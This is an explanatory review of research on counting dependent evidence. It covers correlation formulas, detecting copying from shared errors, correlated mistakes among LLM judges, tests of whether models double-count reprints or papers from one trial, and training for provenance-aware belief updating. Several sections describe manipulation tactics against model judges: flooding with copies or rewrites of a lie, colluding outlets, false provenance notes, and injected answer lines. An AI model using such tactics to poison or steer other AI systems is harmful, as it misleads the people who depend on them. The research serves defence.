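| 0.6 | 68.8% | 10.1% | 1.274 | 1.364 | 69% |
| 1 | 65% | 0% | 1 | 1 | 65% |

For three reports, Clemen and Winkler's formula comes close, giving 76% instead of 74% at a dependence of 0.3. It is much less accurate for thirty agreeing yes-or-no reports, which it treats as equivalent to 3.1 independent ones, enough for 87%. In the exact model, thirty reports can at most reveal the source's reading, which is right only 74.9% of the time, so they are worth at most 1.77 independent reports.

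Dependence matters only when a source's reports all agree. If two of its reports are 1 and the third is 0, the three together are worth exactly one report at every level of dependence below 1, because one report on each side cancels out and the remaining one counts in full.

### Why "count each source once" can be wrong

A common remedy for over-counting is to tell a model to count each source once. For three agreeing reports from one source, this always gives 65%, which is correct when the second and third reports are copies. The figure is too low by 4 percentage points at a dependence of 0.6, by 9 points at 0.3 and by more than 21 points at zero. Counting all three reports in full always gives 87%, which is too high unless the reports are independent.

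The error also depends on how each source's single vote is chosen. Shao and colleagues' version uses the source's earliest report, even if the other two contradict it. Taking the majority of the source's reports instead lowers the average squared error at zero dependence from 0.045 to 0.019. Both rules are exact when the reports are copies.

Shao and colleagues then gave the problem to language models. They generated 2,976 cases ("worlds"), 744 at each of the four levels of dependence. The prompt gave the six reports, the source of each, the prior probability, and all the parameters of the model. Each language model estimated the probability that the state was 1, once with no special instruction and once when told to use only each source's earliest report.

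Without the instruction, at zero dependence, Claude Opus 5.5 came within 0.001 of the correct probability in 743 of the 744 worlds, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in all 744. With the instruction, which is wrong for this case, both models matched the count-once answer in all 744 worlds. Their average squared distance from the correct probability rose by 0.044, which corresponds to a typical error of about 21 percentage points.

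Other models gained from the instruction. Claude Haiku 5.5 tended to over-count, treating three agreeing reports as worth 2.9 at full dependence. The instruction reduced its squared error by 0.030 in that case but raised it by about the same amount at zero dependence. GPT-6 Luna tended to under-count, often repeating the prior probability. At zero dependence it matched the count-once answer in only 165 worlds, yet its squared error fell by 0.014. So checking whether a model follows the instruction doesn't show whether the instruction helps.

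A gentler note worked better for models that were already accurate. It said that copies add nothing, that other reports from a shared source add an amount that depends on how they arose, and that the model should avoid over-counting and under-counting. With this note, none of the four models lost more than 0.0002 at any level of dependence, though Haiku and Luna sometimes gained much more from the blunt rule.

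The experiment tests whether models can weigh evidence when someone tells them exactly how dependent it is. A reader of three migraine articles doesn't have that information. The articles may not even mention the press release, so the reader first has to work out that they share an origin.

### Inferring copying from shared mistakes

Shared mistakes can reveal copying, as they did with the misquoted title that 34 papers repeated. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009) turned this idea into a calculation in *Integrating Conflicting Data*. Accurate sources agree because there is only one right answer, but there are many possible wrong ones, so two sources that worked separately will seldom make the same error.

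Their formula compares two sources over many facts. Let $\alpha$ be the probability, before looking at the data, that one copies from the other. A copier copies any given value with probability $c$, a source working alone is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, and each fact has $n$ possible wrong values. If the sources share $k_t$ true values and $k_f$ false ones and differ on $k_d$, the odds of copying are

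$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\left(1+\frac{c\,\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}\right)^{k_t}\left(1-c+\frac{c\,n}{\varepsilon}\right)^{k_f}(1-c)^{k_d}$$

Take $c = 0.8$, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $n = 10$. Each correct value that the sources share multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2, each shared mistake multiplies them by about 40, and each difference divides them by 5. Suppose two migraine articles give the same three details about the trial, and the probability of copying was 10% before we compared them. If all three details are right, the probability rises to 16%. If one is wrong, for example if both say the trial had 330 adults instead of 300, it rises to 87%.

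The calculation depends on knowing which values are false, but copying can make a false value look like the majority view. Dong and colleagues therefore alternate between estimating which sources copy and choosing the most likely values after discounting those sources' votes. They use the chosen values to estimate the copying again.

In their example, five sources list the employers of five researchers. One source is entirely correct, while two others copy from a third, so a simple majority gets three employers wrong. The method's first round gives an 87% probability of copying between the correct source and another that shares three of its values. Once the method identifies those values as true, the probability drops to 18%, but it remains high for the three sources that share mistakes. This version finds four of the five employers, and a version that also estimates each source's accuracy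 finds all five.

Dong and colleagues discount a likely copier instead of discarding it, because it may have found or checked some values itself. Three sources that agree count as 2.08 votes if each pair has a 40% probability of copying and a copier copies 80% of its values.

The method suits tables in which the same sources cover many facts. Three short articles about one drug may not overlap enough. Li, Dong and colleagues report in *Scaling up Copy Detection* that the method takes 10 to 100 times as long as methods that ignore copying. Two sources may also independently give the same out-of-date figure, so an extension of the method gives common errors less weight as evidence of copying.

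When there are no telltale mistakes, it may be impossible to tell from the reports alone how much the second one adds. Bara (2026) gives a short proof in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*. Suppose two identical reports support a claim, each is right 70% of the time, and the odds were even beforehand. The claim then has a 70% probability if one report is a copy of the other, and 84.5% if they are independent. A program that sees only the reports has to give the same probability in both cases, so it must be off by at least 7 percentage points in one of them.

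Bara also tested software that groups reports by the similarity of their explanations. Changing the wording of four reports changed the number of groups by 1.4 on average. Changing the number of original documents behind them from one to four changed the number of groups by 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. The test was deliberately hard, because the wording came from stock templates unrelated to what each report had found, so it doesn't show how often similarity misleads in practice.

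### Many agents reading one document

Bara's main concern is with AI systems that send one document to many agents and combine their reports. Each report then contains two errors. One is the document's own error, with variance $\sigma^2$, which all the reports share. The other arises when an agent misreads the document, and has variance $\nu^2$. If the agents' misreadings have a correlation of $\gamma$, the reports' total errors have a correlation of

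$$\rho = \frac{\sigma^2 + \gamma\nu^2}{\sigma^2 + \nu^2}$$

This goes straight into Clemen and Winkler's formula. More readings can reduce the second error, but only the part that the agents don't share.

To measure these quantities, Bara had one small language model read invented memos about companies' revenue. The model had to combine three figures from each memo into a total, and even the correct total differed somewhat from the company's true revenue. If the misreadings had been independent, the reports' errors would have had a correlation of 0.33, and 32 readings of a memo would have been worth about 2.9 independent reports. But the model tended to make the same mistake each time it read the same memo. With the measured $\gamma$ of 0.72, the correlation is 0.81 and the 32 readings are worth only 1.2 independent reports.

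Treating readings of the same memo as independent leads to severe overconfidence. With one reading per memo, a range meant to contain the true revenue 95% of the time did so 94% of the time. With 32 readings per memo treated as independent, it did so only 26% of the time. Allowing for the shared memo but not for the shared misreadings raised this to at least 85%, and allowing for both raised it to between 94% and 95.3%. Bara tried the second correction after seeing the first fail, but estimated its parameters from separate memos. When 16 readings came from 16 different memos, treating them as independent did no harm.

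A chain needs more than a list of roots. If three agents read the hospital's paper and agree that patients had four migraine days a month, their agreement is some evidence that the paper reports that figure, but it adds nothing to what the trial showed about the drug. Separate roots aren't always independent. Bara notes that two datasets can sample the same population. Both migraine trials could also have used the same flawed patient diary.

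### Models that make the same mistakes

Using a different model for each reading helps less than one might expect, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

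One pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. By Dong and colleagues' reasoning, this is strong evidence of a common origin, although Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two.

Other researchers have applied Clemen and Winkler's formula to panels of models acting as judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models decide how pairs of sentences relate and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. *SynthAVE* (2026) examined 21 judges for product data, some of them from the same model family. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had judges choose the better of two responses.

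| Panel | Average error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*: 21 judges | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five open-weight models, two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

Even when Kohli's nine judges all agreed, as they did on 319 items, they were right only 91% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time when they all agreed.

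The figure for the three frontier models calls for some caution, because wrong labels can make models appear to share mistakes. These models agreed with the labels about 92% of the time. They would do the same if 4% of the labels were wrong and each model made its own independent mistakes on 4% of the items, and their apparent errors would then have a correlation of about 0.46 from the wrong labels alone. Hossain and colleagues found that adding wrong labels barely changed the correlation among their open-weight judges, but those judges made far more errors of their own.

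A panel can be worth more independent judges without being more accurate. Adding five weaker models to six frontier models doubled the panel's worth from 1.9 to 3.8 independent judges. The 11-model panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority vote of the three frontier models in the table.

Shared mistakes are a particular problem when one model checks another's work. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* reports that models more readily accept a wrong answer from outside if they tend to make the same mistake themselves. A chain should therefore record which model read each source and which model checked that reading, so that a reader doesn't count the reading and the check as independent.

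## Do models discount reports that share an origin, and can they be trained to?

When Shao and colleagues told language models exactly how dependent a set of reports was, the best models weighed the reports almost perfectly. News articles and medical papers don't come with that information, so a model may have to notice for itself that two reports share an origin. Even then, it may still count them as independent evidence.

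### How often the news repeats itself

Metales and colleagues first measured how common copying is in 200,000 English news articles, published by 6,877 outlets from 2017 to 2019. They used software to split the opening of each article into overlapping five-word sequences. Two articles from different outlets counted as near-copies if at least about 60% of the distinct sequences in their openings appeared in both. The software found a near-copy for 18.9% of the articles.

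The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the full collection and left out the matches for many copies. But of 150 linked pairs that the researchers labelled with an AI assistant's help, 27 were wrongly linked because they shared boilerplate such as login pages. Deleting lines that recurred across many articles removed most of these errors and left the overall share at 18.9%.

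Among the other 123 pairs, 52 carried the same news agency story, 40 came from papers with the same owner, 22 were licensed content, and one was an article that an aggregator had republished. Only eight reproduced a press release, as the migraine articles do. The software may have missed others, since journalists often rewrite releases and it can't recognise a rewrite.

### One report or three reprints

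To test whether copies persuade models, Metales and colleagues wrote 80 false claims about invented people and attributed them to invented outlets. Four models acted as judges and answered "True" or "False". None accepted more than 1% of the claims without a report. This is how often they accepted them with reports:

| Judge | One report | Three reprints | Ten reprints | Three reprints and a note | Three reprints and a source table |
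|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 44% | 74% | 42% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 50% | 82% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 0% | 1% |

It is a mistake to accept claims more often after three identical reports than after one. A high acceptance rate isn't a mistake in itself, because it is often reasonable to believe a news report about a stranger. The judges had only the reports to go on, so they accepted true claims about invented people about as often as false ones. When one report became three, Llama 3.2 changed its answer from "False" to "True" on 52 of the 80 claims and never from "True" to "False". The rises for the two Gemini models weren't statistically significant, and Flash's rate had almost no room to rise.

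Reprints made phi4 accept more claims even when it wasn't forced to answer yes or no. With "Unsure" as a third option, it accepted 33% of the claims after one report and 96% after three reprints.

The note in the table described all the reports as reprints of one wire story that counted as one source. A judge that fully applied the note would return to its acceptance rate for a single report, but none of the four did. The note barely changed the rates for Llama 3.2 and phi4. Gemini Pro overcorrected, rejecting every claim, even the true ones, although it had accepted 64% with one report. When "Unsure" was available, it chose that every time, which is easier to defend. The source table, which listed the same wire-story number for each report and gave no instruction, affected Flash and Llama 3.2 more than the note did. Neither had much effect on phi4.

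Gemini Pro accepted all 80 claims when three reports stated each one in different words, but only 36% when a note described the reports as rewrites of one story. Someone could therefore suppress true news by attaching a false note of that kind. False notes describing copies as independent didn't significantly raise any judge's acceptance rate.

### Removing the copies first

If a judge ignores a note about copies, a system can remove the copies before the judge sees them. Metales and colleagues tried this in a simulation of a small model that keeps learning from the news. A judge reads the reports of each claim, and the model trains only on claims the judge accepts. In the protected version, software clusters near-identical reports and shows the judge only the earliest from each cluster. This is a form of the count-once rule, which is right for pure copies.

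The simulated liar published one false report and ten copies of it. Showing the four judges only one report per cluster reduced the share of these lies they accepted by 10 to 24 percentage points, and the share of true claims they accepted by at most 4.2 points. Flash improved least because a single report was already enough for it to accept a claim.

The defence gets weaker as the number of copies grows. The software recognised 92% of lightly edited reprints, and each one it misses looks like a new source. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of ten reprints is $1 - 0.92^{10}$, or 57%.

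Rewriting defeats this software altogether. Three language models each rewrote 200 articles in new words, keeping the facts, and the software linked none of the 600 rewrites to its original. So the researchers added a second test, which ignores wording and compares names, dates, numbers and quotations:

$$\text{novelty} = \frac{\text{items in the later report that the earlier one lacks}}{\text{all items in the later report}}$$

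The system treats the later report as a copy if its novelty is below 0.4. For example, if an article about the migraine drug contains ten such items and eight also appear in an earlier article, its novelty is 0.2, so the system treats it as a copy. This test identified 91% of phi4's rewrites as copies and wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports. A standard comparison of word frequencies distinguished the rewrites from the independent reports about equally well.

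When phi4 added a few invented details to each rewrite, the test caught 74%. It did much worse on ordinary journalism, flagging only 11 of 63 pairs in which two journalists had worked from the same source, because journalists usually add names and figures of their own. The test could easily miss the three migraine articles for the same reason. But an article with new details may deserve some weight of its own, since it isn't a pure copy.

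For a more realistic trial, the researchers inserted claims into 15,084 real news articles and ran both tests on them. The judge still read only the outlet's name and the sentence with the claim.

| Claims accepted | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per cluster | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies in copied articles | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| Lies in rewrites | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
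| Lies in rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| Lies from two colluding outlets | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |
| True claims | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |

The first row overstates the method's benefit, because the method uses the same software that found those copied articles. The rewrites don't have that problem, and the gains on plain rewrites are slightly larger. Llama 3.2's gains came with a 10-point drop in the true claims it accepted, since repetition had been leading it to accept those as well.

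Removing copied reports does not catch collusion, because two outlets can agree on a lie and write it up separately. Metales and colleagues suggest looking beyond the text at agency credits, outlet ownership and publication timing. These signals would mostly help detect hidden copying and common ownership, so two outlets with different owners and a private agreement could still pass as independent.

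### Recognising one trial and crediting it twice

Reprints are the simplest case because their matching text shows that they share an origin. In medicine, though, one trial often produces several papers with different titles, authors and results. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested whether models count such papers as separate studies.

One of their cases concerns a real migraine drug, erenumab. The model starts with the main report of the STRIVE trial, which found that the drug reduces migraine days. The other two papers are a later analysis of STRIVE and a report of a separate trial, ARISE.

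In the recognition task, the model sees both new papers and must identify which one is independent of the first report. In the aggregation task, run in a separate conversation, it sees the first report and only one of the new papers. It then judges the claim and marks whether the evidence includes independent corroboration.

GPT-5.5 picked ARISE in all ten recognition calls, five with the papers in each order. Yet in all five aggregation calls with the later STRIVE paper, it wrongly marked that paper as independent corroboration. The results were the same in two other cases, on asthma and kidney disease. But in all 45 calls that added an exact repeat or no evidence, GPT-5.5 reported a duplicate or no change.

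Among the smaller models, Qwen3-4B showed the same gap in two of the three cases and Ministral-3-8B in one. The researchers couldn't make the comparison in their other cases because too many answers broke the required format. Gemma and Llama were right in only five of ten recognition calls per case, the score a model would get by always picking the paper in the same position.

The gap has at least two possible explanations. In the aggregation task, GPT-5.5 may not have checked which trial the added paper came from. The recognition task draws attention to the difference because it puts a STRIVE paper next to an ARISE paper and includes a question about independence, while the aggregation task has no such cue. Alternatively, GPT-5.5 may have identified the trial but interpreted "independent corroboration" loosely, as another paper that agrees.

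A follow-up on the kidney case somewhat supports the second explanation. Krishna and colleagues told GPT-5.5 either how the papers were related or a general rule about dependent studies. Either one eliminated the error, and GPT-5.5 still credited the independent trial. The general rule didn't say that these papers shared a trial, so GPT-5.5 could evidently work that out once told that it mattered. Qwen made the error in every call, even when given the answer.

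Krishna and colleagues then tried a grouping instruction on two new cases, about early HIV treatment and a drug combination for lung cancer. The prompt labelled each paper with its study and told the model to combine evidence by trial. In both cases, GPT-5.5 made the error in four of five calls without the instruction and in none with it, and it still credited the independent trial every time. Ministral went from five errors to none on lung cancer, but Qwen and Gemma made the error in every call with or without the instruction. Since the prompt added the labels and the instruction together, the result doesn't show which helped.

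The numbers are small, and the researchers chose the cases for their clear contrasts. Five calls with the same input show whether a model is consistent, but not how often it would fail across medicine. The important finding is that a model that correctly says whether papers share a trial may still not use that fact when it weighs the evidence. A test that only has the model identify the links in a dependency chain would miss this.

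### Thirteen models and the pull of separate evidence

*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026), a larger benchmark, finds the same split between knowing and using. It contains 500 invented scenarios in which sources disagree, for example about where an object is. Some people observe the object, and others only pass on what an observer recorded. The researchers change one feature of a scenario at a time and measure how many percentage points the model's choices shift.

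One feature is each observer's track record. Another is whether the reports come from separate original records or from a single shared one. These are the results for seven of the 13 models:

| Model | Identifies the more reliable source | Effect of swapping track records | Effect of separate records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 | 55 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 | 27 |
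| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 | 18 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99% | 1 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 | 0.4 |

All seven could say which source had the better record, but swapping the records reversed every one of GPT-6 Sol's choices and none of Qwen3.8-27B's. The effect of separate records varied almost as widely. (Two of the other models, both small, gave usable answers to fewer than half of the requests.)

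A larger effect isn't necessarily better, because the scenarios leave the disagreement unresolved and so have no correct answer. An effect of 70 points could be too large as easily as an effect of 1 point could be too small. The effects also depend on what else is in the scenario. In a second test, Zhang and colleagues held the number of speakers at two and changed only whether they passed on one record or two. This moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by 42 points, compared with the 1 point in the table. Perhaps the model based its choices in the first test on the track records, so lineage made little difference.

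Qwen3.5-27B came close to the ideal pattern in that second test. Repeating a report moved the model's choices by 2 points, and having another speaker pass on the same report moved them by 6. Giving the second speaker a separate record moved them by 59. The scenarios describe where each message came from, so a model can discount a relayed report without having to infer its origin.

The researchers also tried to change how three Qwen models used this information without adding new evidence. They first restated the relevant facts, then arranged them in a ledger by source, and finally added a general rule for weighing them. For Qwen3.5-27B, restating the facts raised the effect of swapping track records from 1 to 26 points. Arranging them in a ledger didn't increase the effect further, but adding the rule raised it to 64.

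The results for lineage were somewhat different. The ledger increased the effect of separate records by about 10 points in the two larger models, and the rule increased it from 36 to 58 points in the smallest, Qwen3.5-9B. The ledger resembles a dependency chain in table form. Putting one in a model's input evidently helps in some cases, but the rule for using it can matter more, as it did for GPT-5.5 with the medical papers.

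### Why exact repeats sometimes count for little

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* seems to contradict the experiment with reprints. It gave nine models arithmetic problems along with messages proposing an answer, and measured how each message changed the probability of that answer. A second, distinct message for the same answer raised the probability further, but by less than it would have alone. The shortfall was roughly 0.4 to 0.7 of the first message's effect. But when the second message was identical to the first, the models largely discounted it, as they should.

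In the news experiment, three reprints raised phi4's acceptance from 21% to 90%. The best-supported explanation is that each reprint carried the name of a different outlet. When Metales and colleagues attributed all three reprints to one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the false claims, instead of 71%, so the variety of names accounts for its entire rise. phi4 still accepted 62%, so the names explain only part of its rise, and repetition explains the rest.

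The medical results fit this too. GPT-5.5 recognised an exact repeat every time but had trouble when the repeat was a different paper from the same trial. Models seem to detect repeats by surface features, so a new outlet name or title can be enough to lead them to count the same evidence again.

Prior knowledge may also matter. A model that can do some of the arithmetic can check the message against its own answer, but it has no information about an invented person. When the false claims contradicted facts that phi4 had probably learned, it accepted 7% of them with no report and 24% with three reprints, far below the 90% for invented people. The rise from 7% to 24% includes the effect of the first report, so it doesn't isolate what the second and third added.

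The experiments also score responses differently. A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how much the judge's probability changed. If a judge gives "True" a probability of 48% after one report and 52% after two more copies, its answer flips. With many claims near 50%, a small change in probability could produce a large jump in acceptance. The arithmetic study measured probabilities directly, so it would have recorded the same change as small.

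Finally, repeating identical text many times can make a model less likely to accept its claim. Llama 3.2 and phi4 both accepted fewer claims after ten reprints than after three. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) saw a similar effect in small open models. After a model answered a question correctly, they inserted one or more lines asserting a wrong answer, such as "The answer is B", and asked again.

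One unattributed line overturned 92% of the correct answers, and six identical lines overturned 75%. With named speakers, the share rose from 51% for one speaker to 63% for six. Hu and Qu suggest that many identical lines look like tampering. They also warn that a single echoed statement can move a model as much as a genuine majority.

Their experiment isn't good evidence that repetition persuades, however, because one line had a larger effect than six. The effect depended on whether the text looked like evidence. In a related test, six identical lines overturned 99% of correct answers when they were attributed to a "retrieved reference" and 52% when they were called an unrelated random string. A news article or a journal paper looks like evidence each time it appears, which may be why models have trouble discounting a second version.

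None of these experiments varied the sender, the wording and the model's prior knowledge together. The explanation remains tentative until someone varies all three with the same models and the same measure.

### Training a model to count observations

Instructions helped the stronger models but often left the small ones unchanged, which is a reason to try training. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) developed Latent Quotient Evidence Training. It builds on work by Schuster and colleagues, who reduced the effect of repetition by training a model on matched inputs with and without repeated information. The new method also teaches the model how much to change its belief when a report adds new evidence.

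The training examples are short invented cases with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a valve is open. Each gives a prior probability and the past records of several people who take measurements, followed by numbered reports. In each report, the writer states whether they took a new measurement or only read an earlier report, and cites any report they relied on.

The central idea is the evidence set, the set of distinct observations that bear on the question. In the migraine case, the company's trial report, the press release and the three articles all rest on the company's trial, so their evidence set has one member. A fourth article wouldn't change the set, but the hospital's paper would add a second member. Two collections of reports with the same evidence set should lead to the same probability, however many reports each contains.

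### Calculating the right answer

Because the cases are artificial, one can calculate that probability exactly. Let $\pi$ be the prior probability of "yes". For each source $s$, let $n_s^+$ and $n_s^-$ be the number of its distinct observations that say "yes" and "no". Let $\alpha_s$ be one more than the number of past measurements the source got right, and $\beta_s$ one more than the number it got wrong. The target, in log-odds, is

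$$t = \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + \sum_s \log\frac{B(\alpha_s + n_s^+,\ \beta_s + n_s^-)}{B(\alpha_s + n_s^-,\ \beta_s + n_s^+)}$$

where $B$ is the beta function, which here averages over how reliable the source might be, given its record. A relay changes none of the counts, so it leaves the target where it was.

In one of the researchers' examples, the probability that a valve is open starts at 65%. Ava, who has been right eight times and wrong twice, measures it and reports that it is open. With $\alpha = 9$ and $\beta = 3$, her report multiplies the odds by 9/3, or 3, and the probability rises to 85%. Cleo then reads Ava's report and repeats it, which leaves the probability at 85%.

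Now suppose Ben, who has been right five times and wrong once, takes his own measurement and agrees. This multiplies the odds by 6/2, again 3, raising the probability to 94%. If Ava had measured a second time instead, the odds would have been multiplied by only 10/4, or 2.5, for a probability of 93%. Both her measurements depend on how reliable she is, so the second is worth slightly less than Ben's. The target therefore accounts for some partial dependence as well as copies.

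### The four parts of the loss

A training loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. Huang and colleagues define the model's score, $z$, as its log-odds of writing "YES" rather than "NO" as the next word. They write up to 14 matched versions of each case and compare their scores.

The first part, the task loss, compares the model's probability $\hat p$ with the correct probability $p^*$ on seven of the versions:

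$$L_{\text{task}} = -\left[p^* \log \hat p + (1-p^*)\log(1-\hat p)\right]$$

averaged over those versions. This is the ordinary way to train a model towards a known probability.

The second part, the invariance loss, penalises any change in the score when a report adds no relevant evidence. One of its four comparisons is

$$z(\text{base} + \text{relays}) - z(\text{base})$$

which should be zero. The others add relays to a case that also has a new observation, add a single copy, and add an observation irrelevant to the question.

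The third part, the update loss, concerns new evidence that arrives after a run of relays. The model's score should then move by as much as the target does when the same evidence arrives without them:

$$\left[z(\text{relays} + \text{new}) - z(\text{relays})\right] - \left[t(\text{base} + \text{new}) - t(\text{base})\right]$$

Here "relays" means the base case with relays added. Two further comparisons apply the same idea when one new observation follows another from a different source. Without this part, a model could satisfy the invariance loss and still respond too weakly to new evidence after several relays.

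The fourth part, the order loss, penalises any difference in score when two new observations swap places.

The last three parts put each difference through a penalty that grows with its square up to 0.25 and in a straight line after that, so a few large errors don't dominate the training. The full loss is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + 4L_{\text{invariance}} + 2L_{\text{update}} + L_{\text{order}}$$

The correct probabilities reduce every part to its minimum at once, so the parts don't pull against each other in principle.

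### What the training achieved

Huang and colleagues trained two models of about 4 billion parameters, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, three times each on 4,000 cases. For comparison, they trained the same models with the task loss alone. The table gives errors in log-odds, averaged over the three runs:

| | Qwen3-4B, task loss only | Qwen3-4B, full method | Phi-4-mini, task loss only | Phi-4-mini, full method |
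|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in responding to new evidence | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Drift after eight relays | 1.01 | 0.09 | 1.11 | 0.12 |

The update error fell by 41% for Qwen and 44% for Phi, and the drift fell by 91% and 89%. A drift of 1.01 would take a model from 50% to 73% without any new evidence, and a drift of 0.09 only to 52%. Each relay in this test quoted the model's own latest probability back to it, rather than being a fixed copy.

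A model could also avoid drift by never updating its answer, so the researchers measured how well it responded to a single new observation. On Qwen, the error was 0.398 with the task loss and 0.404 with the full method, which is practically the same. They also compared pairs of reports with the same author and result, where one report repeated an old measurement and the other announced a new one.

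A model that separates the two perfectly would score 1 on this comparison, and one that treats them alike would score 0. The full method raised Qwen's score from 0.03 to 0.78 and Phi's from 0.07 to 0.77. The models had learned to respond to the reports' stated origins.

In a further simulation, one to three simulated people repeated each of the model's answers, and the model received these repeats as new reports. More people repeated an answer when the model was more confident in it. After three rounds, drift was 71% lower in Qwen and 91% lower in Phi than with training on the task loss alone. The simulated people followed a fixed formula, so the simulation shows how the feedback could work but doesn't measure how strong it is among real users.

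### How much the comparison proves

The comparison with task-only training favors the full method, because none of the seven versions in the task loss contains a relay. Every extra report in them brings a new observation, so training on them can teach a model to treat any further report as evidence. The full method uses 13 versions, including several with relays. A stronger test would train with the task loss on all 13 versions, with their correct probabilities. Without that test, the large drop in drift shows that a model can learn to discount declared relays, but not that it needs these particular losses to do so.

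A smaller experiment, with one training run per variant of Qwen, gives some idea of what each part does. Training with only the task and invariance losses produced about the same drift as the full method (0.10), but an update error of 0.59 instead of 0.41. Most of the improvement in updating therefore came from the update loss and the additional versions that go with it. Dropping the order loss made the model slightly more sensitive to order and slightly reduced its drift.

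The models also didn't learn the calculation in general. With the full method, Qwen's average update error was below 0.18 on each of the tests with new subjects, longer runs of relays, more complicated citation patterns and new wording. But on cases with unfamiliar prior probabilities and track records, which a model in real use would meet constantly, the error was 0.87, down only from 0.98. These cases account for about 94% of the squared error that remained, and on them the full method made the probabilities themselves slightly less accurate.

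The method also depends on reports that state whether they are new and always cite their sources correctly. Huang and colleagues wrote a simple program that reads the same prompts and calculates the right probability for all 16,800 test inputs, so nobody needs a language model for cases in this format. The training would be valuable if it carried over to ordinary articles and papers, but they haven't tested that. With those, a model would first have to infer how the reports are linked. It would count evidence twice if it mistook a relayed report for a new observation, and discard evidence if it made the opposite mistake.

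The trained model also doesn't produce a chain. It outputs the balance between "YES" and "NO" without listing the observations behind it. It could reach 85% for the valve without showing that the figure rests on Ava's measurement alone, so a person who doubted Ava couldn't see that the answer depended on her. If a model instead reported which observations were distinct and who had made them, the simple program could do the arithmetic, and a reader could correct the links.

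## What happens when models are rewarded for linking claims to evidence?

The first language models trained to cite their sources learned from people. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) searched the web and quoted the pages it used, and DeepMind's GopherCite followed in 2022. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists both among systems that learned from human feedback or annotations, which take time and money to collect, especially for long documents. Newer methods use signals that software can compute, such as a change in a model's probabilities, a match with a published reference or another model's judgement. These signals reward different links between claims and evidence, so models learn different things from them.

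### Rewards for a single citation

SelfCite gets its signal from the model that it trains. The model writes a statement and cites sentences from the documents in its input. Software then holds the statement fixed and calculates how likely the model would be to write it in two situations, one with only the cited sentences in the input and one with everything except them:

$$\text{reward} = \log p(\text{statement} \mid \text{cited sentences}) - \log p(\text{statement} \mid \text{everything else})$$

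This is the sum of how far the probability drops when the cited sentences are removed and how well it is preserved when only those sentences remain in the input.

Suppose the hospital's paper is the only document in the input that reports the migraine result. The model would write "the drug halves migraine days" with 60% probability given only the paper, and 3% given only the other documents. Citing the paper then earns a reward of log(0.60/0.03), or about 3. If the model already knows the result and would write the statement with 60% probability in both cases, the reward is log(0.60/0.60), or zero.

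A post-rationalised citation therefore gets no reward, which is an advantage over checking only whether the source supports the statement. But omitting the citation gets no reward either, so the training doesn't discourage decorative citations. It also doesn't discourage answering from memory, because the statement never changes.

Repeated evidence is a problem for this formula, as it is for ContextCite. If the input contains the three news articles instead of the hospital's paper, citing one of them gets almost no reward, while citing all three gets a reward of about 3. The highest reward therefore goes to a citation that lists every copy without showing that the copies share an origin.

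Chuang and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter model that could already cite. The model proposed ten citations for each statement, and software kept the one with the highest reward. They then trained the model to prefer responses with these citations over the same responses with its original ones. The training raised its average citation F1 across five tasks from 73.8 to 77.9. Choosing the best of ten citations again after training raised the score to 79.1. The accuracy of the answers stayed about the same.

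Citations in published papers can also serve as labels, with no extra annotation. In *ATTRICITE*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) masked a citation in a passage from a computer science paper and had a small model, Qwen3-4B, search the database Semantic Scholar for the missing reference. The reward was 1 if the model chose the cited paper and 0 otherwise. After training on 350 passages, the model chose correctly for 59.8% of 299 test passages, up from 49.4%. Searching for the first eight content words of each passage and taking the top result found the cited paper for 35.5%. The much larger Gemma 4 31B scored 72.0% without this training.

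The reward doesn't depend on whether the cited paper supports the passage. Choi and colleagues treat that check as a separate step. The model also learns to repeat authors' bad citation habits. If the training passages came from the literature on the muscle disease that Greenberg studied, the model would get far more reward for citing the four supportive papers than for citing the six critical ones.

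Neither method helps when a model answers from memory and has no document to cite. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) gives every document in the pretraining data an identifier, then uses examples instead of a reward to train the model to answer with the identifier of a supporting document. The examples cover only some of the documents, and the model is tested on whether it can cite the others, which appeared only in the pretraining data.

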